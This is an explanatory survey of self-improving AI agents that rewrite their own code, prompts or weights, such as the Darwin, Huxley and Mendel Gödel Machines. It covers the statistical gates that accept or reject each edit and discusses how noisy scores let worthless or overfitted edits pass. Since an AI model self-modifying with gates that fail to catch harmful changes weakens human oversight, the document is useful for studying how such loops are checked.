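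The chance of choosing a version is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A version with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of its tasks and 0.047 if it solves 20%, so the better version is about ten times as likely to become a parent. After nine working children, the better version's weight drops to 0.05, about the same as the weaker version's weight with no children. Every version without a perfect score keeps some chance of being a parent.

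Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It reads the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the patch the parent wrote, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. o1 is prompted to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written like an issue a programmer might file on GitHub. The parent then treats this issue as an ordinary coding task and edits a copy of its own code to produce the child.

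Testing happens in stages to save money. The child first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of real bug reports from Python projects, each checked by people for solvability. On this benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140.

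Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it solves fewer tasks than its parent. Scores affect which versions become parents, how thoroughly the system tests them, and which version the researchers report at the end. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) could still edit code. The size of the archive therefore doesn't measure how many versions were improvements.

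The low bar preserved the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent. Two children in that line, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a rule requiring a higher score each time would have ended the line at round 4. Some drops in score may be bad luck in testing, in which case the open archive keeps good versions that would otherwise be rejected. Others may be real setbacks that happen to make a later improvement possible.

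The agent cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work.

### The 2025 results

In 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) as the frozen base model, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Claude wrote the edits in the Polyglot run too, but the agents used the cheaper o3-mini when they were tested. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

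The edits were sensible and fairly ordinary. Changes to the file tool let it show selected lines and replace a particular string instead of overwriting the whole file. Later versions of the agent made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account, and had a model choose the best one.

These results are from 2025, and both the models and the benchmark are now outdated. By August 2026, the unedited starting agent in *Mendel Gödel Machine* scored 68.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a fairly small open model, well above the Darwin machine's best score. SWE-bench problems have also been public long enough that newer models may have seen them in training. The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is still evidence about the method, since the base model stayed the same, but it doesn't show how well coding agents perform now.

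### Why the best of many versions looks better than it is

The 50.0% is the highest score among dozens of versions, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be above that version's true success rate. Suppose a loop produces 40 equally good versions, each with a 40% chance of solving a task, and tests each on 60 tasks. A typical version solves 24, give or take about 4. The luckiest of the 40 will solve about 32 on average, or roughly 54%, which would look like a 14-point gain over the true rate of 40%.

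Real scores usually vary somewhat less than this, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that every version gets the same result. Retesting the highest-scoring versions also helps. If the lucky version from the example attempts 140 more tasks, it will solve about 56 of them, and its overall score will fall to 88 out of 200, or 44%. That removes most of the false gain. The rest would disappear if the researchers chose that version before the retest and reported only its score on the 140 new tasks.

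The Polyglot run seems to show the effect. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, a gain of 24 points, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full 225-task benchmark, a gain of 16.5. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and got an average best score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The small spread shows that the search gives consistent results, but repeating the search doesn't correct the bias, because each score comes from that run's best agent.

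Tests on a different benchmark avoid the problem. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, although no Polyglot result had influenced its selection. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the starting agent's 20.0%. Swapping the base model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% against the starting agent's 19.0%. The evolved Polyglot agent barely beat the starting agent with either of two Claude models (33.3% against 32.0%, and 36.8% against 35.6%). Zhang and colleagues count these last results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but gains of just over one point are very weak evidence. Most of the changes found in the Polyglot run may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

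### Archives and single-line loops

Two earlier systems had no branching archive. The Gödel Agent (Yin and colleagues, 2024) is a single system that solves tasks and repeatedly rewrites itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it the first framework of this kind built on a language model. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA; Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) tests its versions and always builds on the best one so far, which also does the editing. One sub-agent studies the stored record of past versions and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies it.

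Always building on the highest-scoring agent is risky when scores are noisy. Suppose that agent has a true solve rate of 40% but scored 54% by luck. A new version with a true rate of 48% will usually score below 54%, so the loop keeps editing the worse agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would add the better version to its archive, where it could be selected for further modification.

The evidence that archives help is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a variant that always built on the best agent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, and one that kept only its latest working agent reached 23.0%. But when a different team ran the Darwin machine and SICA from the same starting agent, their final agents solved 32 (53.3%) and 30 (50.0%) of 60 SWE-bench tasks, even though SICA had run into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. On Polyglot the scores were 27.1% and 25.4%, a difference of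 about one task. An archive may well matter more over longer runs, but neither comparison shows how much.

### When an agent's score is a poor guide to its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) did that rerun for *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, while testing a different rule for choosing parents. The Darwin machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption is often wrong.

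A bug-fixing agent with a higher benchmark score may have worse descendants than one with a lower score. For example, one version might have a long list of special instructions in its prompt, which helps it fix a few more bugs but makes the prompt hard to extend. Another version might have tidier code for loading tools. It fixes no more bugs than before, but its descendants can add new tools easily.

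Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. For SICA, it was 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot.

Their alternative is clade metaproductivity, or CMP. A clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's CMP is the expected quality of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

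$$\text{CMP}(\mathcal{T}, a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)} U(a')\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current archive, $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the archive when the budget runs out, $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that final archive, and $U$ is an agent's true success rate. This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. The general definition uses whichever agent in the clade the search would select.

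Nobody can observe the future archive, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP from the tests it has already run. It adds up all the passes in a clade and divides by the total number of tests:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{passes in the clade of } a}{\text{passes} + \text{failures in the clade of } a}.$$

For example, suppose agent A solved 24 of 60 tasks and its two children solved 33 and 36, while agent B solved 30 and its children solved 24 and 21. B's own score is higher, at 50% against A's 40%. But A's clade passed 93 of 180 tests, or 52%, and B's passed 75, or 42%. The Darwin machine would favor B as the next parent, and the Huxley machine would favor A.

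The estimate averages past results, whereas CMP concerns the best future result. Wang and colleagues narrow this gap by giving stronger agents more tests, which moves the average toward the results of the clade's best members. They compared the estimate with the best descendants' scores, after removing the results most directly tied to the answer, and found correlations of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. These correlations give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more test results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444, but the Polyglot correlation rises to 0.873.

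A low correlation doesn't prove that being good at tasks and being good at improving are separate abilities. If luck strongly affects every agent's score, the scores will poorly predict how well descendants perform, even when the agents' real abilities predict it well. Pooling results across a clade averages out some of the luck, which could by itself improve the predictions. The explanation hardly matters for choosing parents, but it matters a great deal for claiming that one agent is a better improver than another.

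### How the Huxley machine spends its tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent as soon as it is created. It may keep testing an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row before returning to a more promising older one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time and decides after each whether to run another or create a new agent. It creates an agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of existing agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

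For each agent, the program draws a random success rate from the range that is plausible given the agent's results so far, then tests the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it still gets tested sometimes. The program chooses parents in the same way, but uses the results of whole clades. As the budget runs down, the ranges narrow and the program explores less.

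To reduce the effect of lucky scores on a few tests, the program makes its final choice using a pessimistic estimate of each agent's success rate, the first percentile of its plausible range, and selects the agent with the highest estimate. An agent that passed 9 of 10 tests has a first percentile of about 53%, while one that passed 45 of 60 has about 60%, so the second wins despite its lower raw score. The winner's published score can still be too high if it comes from the tasks used in the search.

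With 800 tests and the same starting agent, the Huxley machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%) and the Darwin machine solved 32 (53.3%). On Polyglot, they scored 30.5% and 27.1%, also a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time is more convincing. The Huxley machine used 517 allocated CPU-hours on SWE-bench, against 1,231 for the Darwin machine, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Part of this reduction comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from CMP.

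A longer run used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. A fairer check used 207 tasks the search had never seen, from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. The evolved agent solved 83 of them (40.1%), against 72 (34.8%) for its ancestor and 82 (39.6%) for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent with the same base model. Wang and colleagues describe their agent as human-level, and the one-task difference supports calling it a tie with SWE-agent.

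### What Theorem 1 shows

The paper's Theorem 1 links CMP to Schmidhuber's design. It states that access to an oracle for CMP, an imaginary device that always returns the true value, is enough to implement a Gödel machine in a simplified setting. The setting rests on these assumptions:

- only the quality of the final agent counts, with no reward along the way
- tests are repeatable, so that earlier events do not affect an agent's expected result on a task
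- the machine's axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function
- the budget is finite and known, each self-edit costs exactly one unit of it, and proofs cost nothing

The proof relies on the fact that this simplified Gödel machine can never return to an agent it has discarded. At each step, it holds a parent and a child and keeps one of them, which then produces the next child. The final agent must therefore belong to the clade of whichever agent the machine keeps now, so the best expected result of keeping an agent is that agent's CMP. The optimal policy is to keep the agent with the higher CMP at every step, and the parent in a tie. The Gödel machine's proofs would justify the same choice.

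The assumptions remove most of the original problem's difficulty. Schmidhuber's machine has to weigh a rewrite against the time that further searching would take, but here searching for proofs takes no time. The oracle then supplies the CMP, the one quantity that is still hard to know. The theorem shows why a clade's prospects are worth estimating, but it does not show that the pooled pass rate is close to the true CMP, or how much worse the search becomes when it isn't. The real Huxley machine also differs from the theorem's because it keeps every version and can return to any of them.

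### Giving the proposer more to read

The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps the Huxley machine's method of choosing parents but changes the evidence used to propose each edit. In the earlier systems, the proposer usually works from one log of one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* calls this clonal mutation and adds two alternatives. Reaction-norm mutation looks for a recurring weakness by comparing the same agent's logs on two tasks, at least one of which it failed. Cross-lineage hybridization compares two agents from different lineages on the same task. If one succeeded, the other edits its own code to adopt the behavior that made the difference, without directly copying any code. Neither comparison needs extra tests because the logs are already in the archive.

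A simple model shows why a second log could help. Suppose an agent has 100 features, each either right or wrong, and every task needs 5 of them to be right. One failed task leaves 5 suspects. If a second task failed because of the same single fault, the expected number of features that both tasks need is

$$1 + \frac{(5-1)^2}{100-1} \approx 1.16.$$

The chance of picking out the real fault rises from 20% to about 86%, but only if both failures have the same cause. Otherwise, the overlap may contain neither fault. The paper's simulations assume a smaller improvement, with the new kinds of edit at most twice as likely to fix a fault. When they are no more likely to fix one, the advantage over the Huxley machine disappears.

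In the main experiment, both machines started from the same agent, used the same open base model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), and were limited to 200 tests and 24 edits. The table gives the scores of the starting agent and of the agent each machine selected.

| Task set | Starting agent | Huxley machine | Mendel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, nominally 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

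On SWE-bench, the Mendel machine's lead of 5 points is 3 tasks out of 60. For an agent that solves about 75% of tasks, the standard error of one such score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{60}} \approx 0.056,$$

or 5.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 8 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, which probably reduces the noise, but even the most favorable case is weak. Suppose the Mendel agent solved every task that the Huxley agent solved, plus three more. If the agents were equally good, three differences would all point the same way a quarter of the time, as three coin tosses do.

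The Polyglot result is much stronger. The percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, with the Huxley agent solving 46 and the Mendel agent 55. A nine-task gap is unlikely to be luck in testing. The Mendel agent also solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark, or 93.3%, so unlike the Darwin machine's score, its score did not drop on new tasks. When the researchers tested the Polyglot agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the Mendel agent solved 16, the starting agent 10 and the Huxley agent 8.

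The scores also depend on luck in the search itself. A second run of the same method would produce different edits and a different final agent, and the table has only one run of each method. The paper's own experiments suggest that this variation may be large. Without hybridization, the Mendel machine reached 74.6% on Polyglot, and without reaction-norm mutation it reached 79.7%. The Huxley machine, which has neither, reached 77.9%. Perhaps the two kinds of comparison work only in combination, or perhaps scores vary by several tasks from one run to the next. *Mendel Gödel Machine* acknowledges that the cost of experiments limited the number of repeat runs.

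*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) takes sharing between lineages further. Its system picks two parents at a time, pools their past edits, failed attempts and test results, and lets each parent use the whole pool when it edits itself. It ranks potential parents by $\alpha\sqrt{\text{novelty}}$, where $\alpha$ is the agent's score and novelty measures how much the set of tasks the agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four most similar agents. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, children enter the archive if they compile and can do basic coding.

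The best group-evolved agent scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for a version of the Darwin machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench does not measure self-improvement, because the researchers switched the base model from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two-thirds of the way through the run. They made the same switch in the Darwin runs, so the comparison between the two methods is fairer. But the two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks, since 56.7% matches 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of 500. If the baseline was scored on only 60 tasks, the gap of 14.3 points is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

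### Screening edits before testing them

Testing accounts for much of the cost of these systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. At that rate, testing the 41 children that passed the initial 10-task check cost about $14,000 of the $22,000 total. The check avoids the cost of further tests on broken children, but not the cost of writing them and running them on the first 10 tasks.

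*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, by Darzi, Balija and He, screens proposed edits earlier, ranking them before any of them run. Its ranking formula beat one that considered only the parent's score. The gain was measured on reserved problems, so it is not inflated by reporting the best score in a search. But the gain was less than three percentage points, on short exercises where most of the agents' answers were already correct, so it is unclear how much screening would help with the much longer tasks in SWE-bench.

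If 10 of 100 proposed edits are good and the budget covers 20 tests, a random sample of 20 would include 2 good edits on average. A screen that doubles the share of good edits among those tested would raise that average to 4 on the same testing budget.

Screening does little about lucky scores. In the earlier example, the best of 40 equally good versions scored about 14 points too high. With 20 versions, the best would still score about 12 points too high. A screen can also reject good edits without anyone noticing, because nobody tests what it rejects. This risk is greater if the screen relies on the parent's score, which Wang and colleagues found to be a weak predictor of how well an agent's descendants do. One safeguard is to test a few randomly chosen rejected edits. If they do as well as the edits that passed, the screen is not helping.

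## Accepting a change by statistical test

A statistical gate accepts a candidate only if its test results would be unlikely for a version no better than the incumbent. This is less certain than the Gödel machine's proofs, but the operator can set a limit on the error rate in advance. A gate that accepts any rise in score also has an error rate, which is much higher than most people would guess.

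### Why "keep it if the score rose" fails

Suppose the bug-fixing agent and a candidate are equally good. On 40 test tasks, they get the same result on 32 and different results on 8. Each of the 8 disagreements is then like a coin toss, and the candidate gets the higher score if it wins at least 5 of them. The probability of that is

$$\frac{56 + 28 + 8 + 1}{256} \approx 0.36,$$

where the top line counts the ways to win exactly 5, 6, 7 or 8 tosses out of 8. If the loop tries 50 worthless candidates and reruns both versions each time, it will accept about 18 of them. Harmful changes get through as well. A candidate that wins only 40% of its disagreements makes the agent worse, yet it has a 17% chance of passing.

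A larger test set helps only against the harmful candidate. With 400 tasks and 80 disagreements, that candidate's chance of being accepted falls to about 3%, but the worthless candidate's chance rises to about 46%, because exact ties become rarer and the rule accepts any improvement in score, however small.

Reusing the same 40 tasks in every round makes the problem worse. Rerunning the agents averages out luck in their answers, but not in the choice of tasks. Suppose 3 of the 40 bugs involve dates. A proposer that reads the failure logs may add a paragraph about date formats to the agent's instructions, which helps with those 3 bugs and almost nothing else. If edits like this win 70% of their disagreements on the reused tasks, they pass 81% of the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the process to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whichever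 look significant. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, but an open-ended loop has no fixed number of tests.

### Paired comparison and the e-process

PACE is a gate that runs the current version and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores every task that both pass or both fail. Using the same tasks keeps either version from benefiting from an easier set. If each version solved half of all tasks and ran on its own random set of 40, the difference between their scores would typically vary by about 4.5 tasks through luck. If they ran on the same tasks and got different results on 8 of them, the difference would typically vary by about 2.8 tasks.

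The gate then treats the disagreements as a series of bets. A running total starts at 1. A task that only the candidate solves is a win and multiplies the total by 1.5, while a task that only the incumbent solves is a loss and multiplies it by 0.5. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the total is

$$E = 1.5^w \times 0.5^l.$$

PACE accepts the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first. Eight straight wins give 25.6, which is enough to pass. Ten wins and two losses give 14.4, which is too low, but eleven wins and two losses give 21.6. The order can also matter, because PACE stops the first time $E$ reaches 20. If the first eight disagreements are all wins, PACE accepts the candidate even if later tasks would have produced losses.

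The threshold of 20 limits the chance of accepting a worthless candidate to 5%. For such a candidate, each bet is equally likely to raise or lower the total by half, so the average total stays at 1. If the candidate had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, those cases alone would push the average above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. The 5% limit holds however often one checks the total and whenever one stops, which makes the total an e-process.

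An ordinary paired test would accept ten wins out of twelve, since a fair coin does that well only 1.9% of the time. That figure holds only if the tester fixed the number of disagreements in advance. Someone who checks after every task and stops at the first favorable result has many more chances to get one by luck. The e-process allows checking after every task but requires stronger evidence.

In the example with 8 disagreements, a candidate has to win all 8 to pass, and a worthless one has a 1 in 256 chance of doing so. Fifty worthless candidates would produce about 0.2 false acceptances on average, instead of 18.

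The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run with 200 worthless candidates could produce as many as 10 false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn tried a correction that controls false acceptances across rounds, but at its strictest setting it missed the one real improvement available. The guarantee also assumes that a worthless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each disagreement. The date-format edit breaks that assumption because it really is better on the reused tasks. ZayxShawn offers no proof for this case and relies on experiments to show that the gate still works.

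### What PACE did in experiments

In the main experiments, a frozen Qwen2.5 model answered school maths problems with an editable system prompt. In each round, a second model proposed one change to the prompt, and the gate tested it on a reused set of 40 problems. ZayxShawn then checked each accepted change on 120 fresh problems and counted it as a false acceptance if accuracy did not rise. This check is also subject to error, so it may have mislabelled some very small gains.

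In the controlled setting, the prompt began with one harmful instruction, and removing it would bring a large gain. ZayxShawn ran this test five times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five times with a 3-billion-parameter model. The greedy gate accepts any change that raises the score. It accepted an average of 3.4 changes per run with the smaller model, of which 42% were false, and 3.0 with the larger one, of which 30% were false. PACE accepted one change per run, and none were false. Both gates raised the smaller model's accuracy by 57 points. PACE raised the larger model's accuracy by 74 points and the greedy gate raised it by 54, but ZayxShawn does not claim a real difference in the averages because the greedy results varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

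In the controlled experiment, a simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE. It is therefore better evidence for pairing and a significance threshold than for the e-process. Early stopping did let PACE use about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate.

The other setting had no planted improvement, and the model sampled its answers at random, so they varied from run to run. Over three runs at each model size, the greedy gate accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the 3-billion model lost none, even though every change the gate accepted for it was false. PACE accepted one change across the three runs at each of the two smaller sizes and none at the largest. Smaller trials on a second maths benchmark and on science questions showed the same pattern.

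This evidence comes from one independent author, who tested only prompt changes on one family of small models. The percentages of false acceptances also depend on how many proposals were worthless, so they don't predict the rate for a coding agent with a better proposer. The arithmetic behind the problem still applies to any loop that compares noisy scores.

### An error budget for the whole run

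Limiting the familywise error, the chance of even one false acceptance in a whole run, requires a gate that is stricter with each candidate than PACE is. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) build such a gate, the Statistical Gödel Machine, in *SGM*. They argue that self-modification needs this stronger limit because accepted edits stay in the system, so a single harmful one can do lasting damage.

The operator sets an error budget $\delta$ for the run, and the gate spends part of it on each test. The chance of at least one false acceptance is never more than the sum of the chances for the individual tests, so the run stays within budget as long as the parts add up to no more than $\delta$. Wu and colleagues divide the budget with a harmonic schedule. If the run allows $B$ tests, test number $k$ gets

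$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k H_B}, \qquad H_B = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{B}.$$

With a 5% budget and three tests, the shares are 2.73%, 1.36% and 0.91%. Dividing by $H_B$ makes the shares add up to the full budget for any $B$.

Wu and colleagues screen each candidate on a few training runs, which is enough to reveal many poor ones, so that they don't waste the budget on them. They send only the promising candidates to a larger confirmation test with new random seeds. In their preferred version, $k$ counts confirmations, so a candidate that fails the screening uses none of the budget. Without new seeds, a candidate that got lucky in screening would benefit from the same luck in the confirmation test.

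The harmonic schedule still needs to know $B$ in advance. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, avoids this with shares that shrink slightly faster:

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{3.39\, k\, (\ln(k+1))^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ even if the tests never end. The table shows what each rule would require with PACE's bets, where a candidate passes when $E$ reaches $1/\delta_k$. It assumes a budget of 5% and, in the two middle rows, a run of 200 tests.

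| Rule | Straight wins needed, 1st test | 10th test | 200th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every candidate, no limit for the run | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Equal shares of a 5% budget | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Harmonic schedule | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| Sengupta's open-ended schedule | 9 | 21 | 32 |

Protecting a run of 200 tests against false acceptances takes a good deal more evidence, but the number of wins required grows slowly with the number of tests, because each additional win multiplies the evidence. The schedules also favour early candidates, so they work better for a loop that finds its best ideas first than for one that needs time to find them.

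Wu and colleagues tested their preferred version by adding an artificial gain of four percentage points to every candidate at confirmation. When the gate counted only confirmations, it accepted a candidate at the first confirmation, in round 1, and used 0.0748 of a budget of 0.10. When it counted every round, it accepted nothing and used 0.0388. But in the second run no candidate reached confirmation until round 3, and by then the share had fallen to a third of its original size. Each version was run only once, so the comparison illustrates how the schedules work but doesn't measure how much better one is.

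### What the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted and rejected

The edits in these experiments changed the settings of training and optimisation programs. None involved a language-model agent. The table below gives the main results. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

| Task | Edit | Incumbent | Candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image classification | Smaller training batches | 85.5% | 87.9% | Accepted |
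| CIFAR-100, image classification | New weight decay and weight averaging | 56.05% | 61.56% | Accepted |
| ImageNet-100, image classification | Less blending of training images | 76.65% | 72.62% | Rejected |
| CartPole, balancing a simulated pole | Eight sets of new training settings | 493.4 | 447.7 on average | All rejected |
| LunarLander, landing a simulated craft | Settings seeded by hand | −479.5 | 33.7 | Accepted |
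| Rastrigin, minimising a test function | One optimiser setting | 21.41 | 20.86 | Accepted |

The accepted CIFAR-100 edit was the sixth of ten proposals, and the gate rejected the other nine. Confirmation proved useful on ImageNet-100, where a candidate appeared to gain up to 2.9 points in 4 short screening runs but was 4 points worse in 12 longer runs. Both luck and the longer training may have contributed to the reversal, and the confirmation test catches both.

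Most of these decisions depend on a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true gain is unlikely to fall below. For $n$ paired results between $a$ and $b$, the simplest bound is

$$\text{mean gain} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_k)}{2n}},$$

and the gate accepts if it is above zero. The formula needs a known limit on how far two results can differ. For LunarLander, Wu and colleagues set the limit at 600 points, although one pair of runs differed by more than 1,300, so the certificate can apply only to a capped version of the gain. The gain itself is hardly in doubt, since the candidate won all 19 paired runs by at least 165 points. The Rastrigin acceptance is much weaker, because the budget there allowed an error rate of 30% to 35%. In two tests with 80 runs each, the average scores were identical to two decimal places, but the gate accepted one candidate and rejected the other.

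The paper also describes an e-process version, but as written, its running total starts at 1 only for the first candidate and then carries over to each later one. A good candidate can push the total up to the threshold, and the next candidate then starts from there, however poor it is. The gate should reset the total for each candidate and use the schedule to set each threshold. The paper's choice of stake is also unsuitable for pass-or-fail tasks, because a single loss would permanently reduce the total to zero.

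### Edits that break what already worked

An edit can improve the average score while breaking tasks that the agent used to solve. If the search tool helps the agent fix 9 additional bugs but makes it fail on 8 it used to fix, the score rises by one bug and a greedy gate accepts the edit. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) designed a gate that counts these losses separately. It judges edits to a skill document, a set of written procedures that an agent consults while working.

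With $w$ wins and $l$ losses on the same tasks, SAGE accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- $w - \lambda l$ is above zero, where $\lambda$ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for a loss
- an exact paired test finds the wins reliable at a chosen level
- the share of previously solved tasks that the edit breaks stays below a cap

When $\lambda = 1$, the paired test compares the candidate's wins and losses with the results of tossing a fair coin. Five wins and three losses fail, because a coin does at least that well 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses pass easily, with an error rate of about 0.4%. When $\lambda = 2$, the test requires evidence that the candidate wins more than two-thirds of its disagreements, and the error rate for eight straight wins rises to about 4%.

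Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy gate on five benchmarks and four current open models, using the same proposer and budget. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. On a set of research-level maths questions, for example, DeepSeek-V4 scored 48.78 with SAGE and 34.15 with the greedy gate. On the same questions, accepted edits broke 36.5% of previously solved tasks under the greedy gate and none under SAGE. SAGE's cap on losses should reduce such breakage by design, so the final scores are the more informative result.

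A version with the paired criterion but no significance test achieved 6.20 of the 8.73 points, so most of the benefit came from penalising losses. The significance test, which guards against luck, added about 2.5 points. The paper gives no margins of error, so each of the smaller gains of one or two points is uncertain, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because the gains are consistently in the same direction.

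These are the best results so far for a strict gate on agents of realistic strength. But they cover only edits to an instruction document, and the error limit applies to one comparison at a time. Wang and colleagues say they do not control the error over a run that keeps reusing the same validation tasks.

### When an edit changes its own test conditions

The tests described so far assume that an agent faces the same tasks whichever version is running. In use, an agent's behaviour can affect what it meets next. If the bug-fixing agent starts clearing easy bugs faster, for instance, the ones left over will be harder. Sengupta allows for this by reducing the lower bound on the gain:

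$$L = \text{lower bound on the mean gain} - \varepsilon W_1.$$

$W_1$ measures how much the two versions' scores differ, as the smallest average change that would turn one set of scores into the other. The number $\varepsilon$ represents how strongly changes to the agent alter its working conditions. The gate accepts the edit if $L$ is no lower than a small negative tolerance.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the lower bound on the gain is 0.04, and $W_1$ is 0.10. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, then $L$ is 0.01 and the edit passes. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, then $L$ is −0.01, and the edit fails unless the tolerance covers the shortfall. The decision depends on $\varepsilon$, which the operator has to choose, and Sengupta concedes that there is no way to estimate it with a guarantee during a run. $W_1$ is also never smaller than the average gain, so bigger improvements lead to bigger deductions.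 If $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more and the tolerance is zero, no improvement can pass. A generous tolerance, however, lets through slightly harmful edits.

Sengupta calls it an open conjecture that the error guarantee survives inside a self-modifying loop. The practical evidence is also thin, since the gate accepted no edits in its only live run, on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 36 tasks in that run, while an earlier control run of the same configuration solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to luck, but the system also saves the best patch that a rejected candidate produces, which may have contributed.

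The paper's full system solved 34 of the 52 tasks, but this gate was switched off for that run because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes and everything else together took about 7. Sengupta credits the system with a gain of 5 tasks over the control. But if the score can rise by 7 tasks when the gate has accepted nothing, one run of each configuration cannot show that the 5-task gain is real.

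### An agent that kept one edit in four nights

The gates described so far apply to changes to prompts, settings or scaffolds. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights without training. The model does household tasks in a text simulation, and it often wastes a step by reaching the length limit before it names an action. After working for a while, it has a "night" in which it reviews its records, writes small edits to its weights and tests them.

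Each test compares the edited model with the version from the start of the night, using the same tasks and random seeds. The test report labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. This threshold is weak by itself because a worthless edit will appear to be an improvement about 2% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in 13 independent tests is about 26%. The main protection is a confirmation test on 256 tasks that the model has not been able to use, which it is allowed to run once, at the end of the night. The model should keep the edit only if the fault it was meant to fix has clearly become rarer and the share of completed tasks has not clearly fallen.

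The model kept an edit on the second of four nights. In the confirmation, the share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 points, nearly six standard errors. Fan and colleagues then ran thousands of episodes on separate held-out tasks, and completion rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, a gain with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points. On the fourth night, task completion seemed to rise in the model's own tests, but the confirmation did not support this and the model withdrew the edit. It withdrew its edits on the other two nights without asking for a confirmation. A smaller, 9-billion-parameter model edited itself without running any tests, and its edit failed the confirmation.

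The large held-out test makes this good evidence for one accepted edit, but Fan and colleagues claim much more when they describe "multi-round, stable, continual self-improvement". The gain persisted over the two nights after the second because the weights didn't change. The model also made the final decision to keep or withdraw each edit, following instructions that a short program could have enforced. The researchers reserved only 300 tasks for confirmations, so any two confirmations share at least 212. If many more nights follow, the reserved tasks will gradually become another reused test set.

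### What strict gates reject

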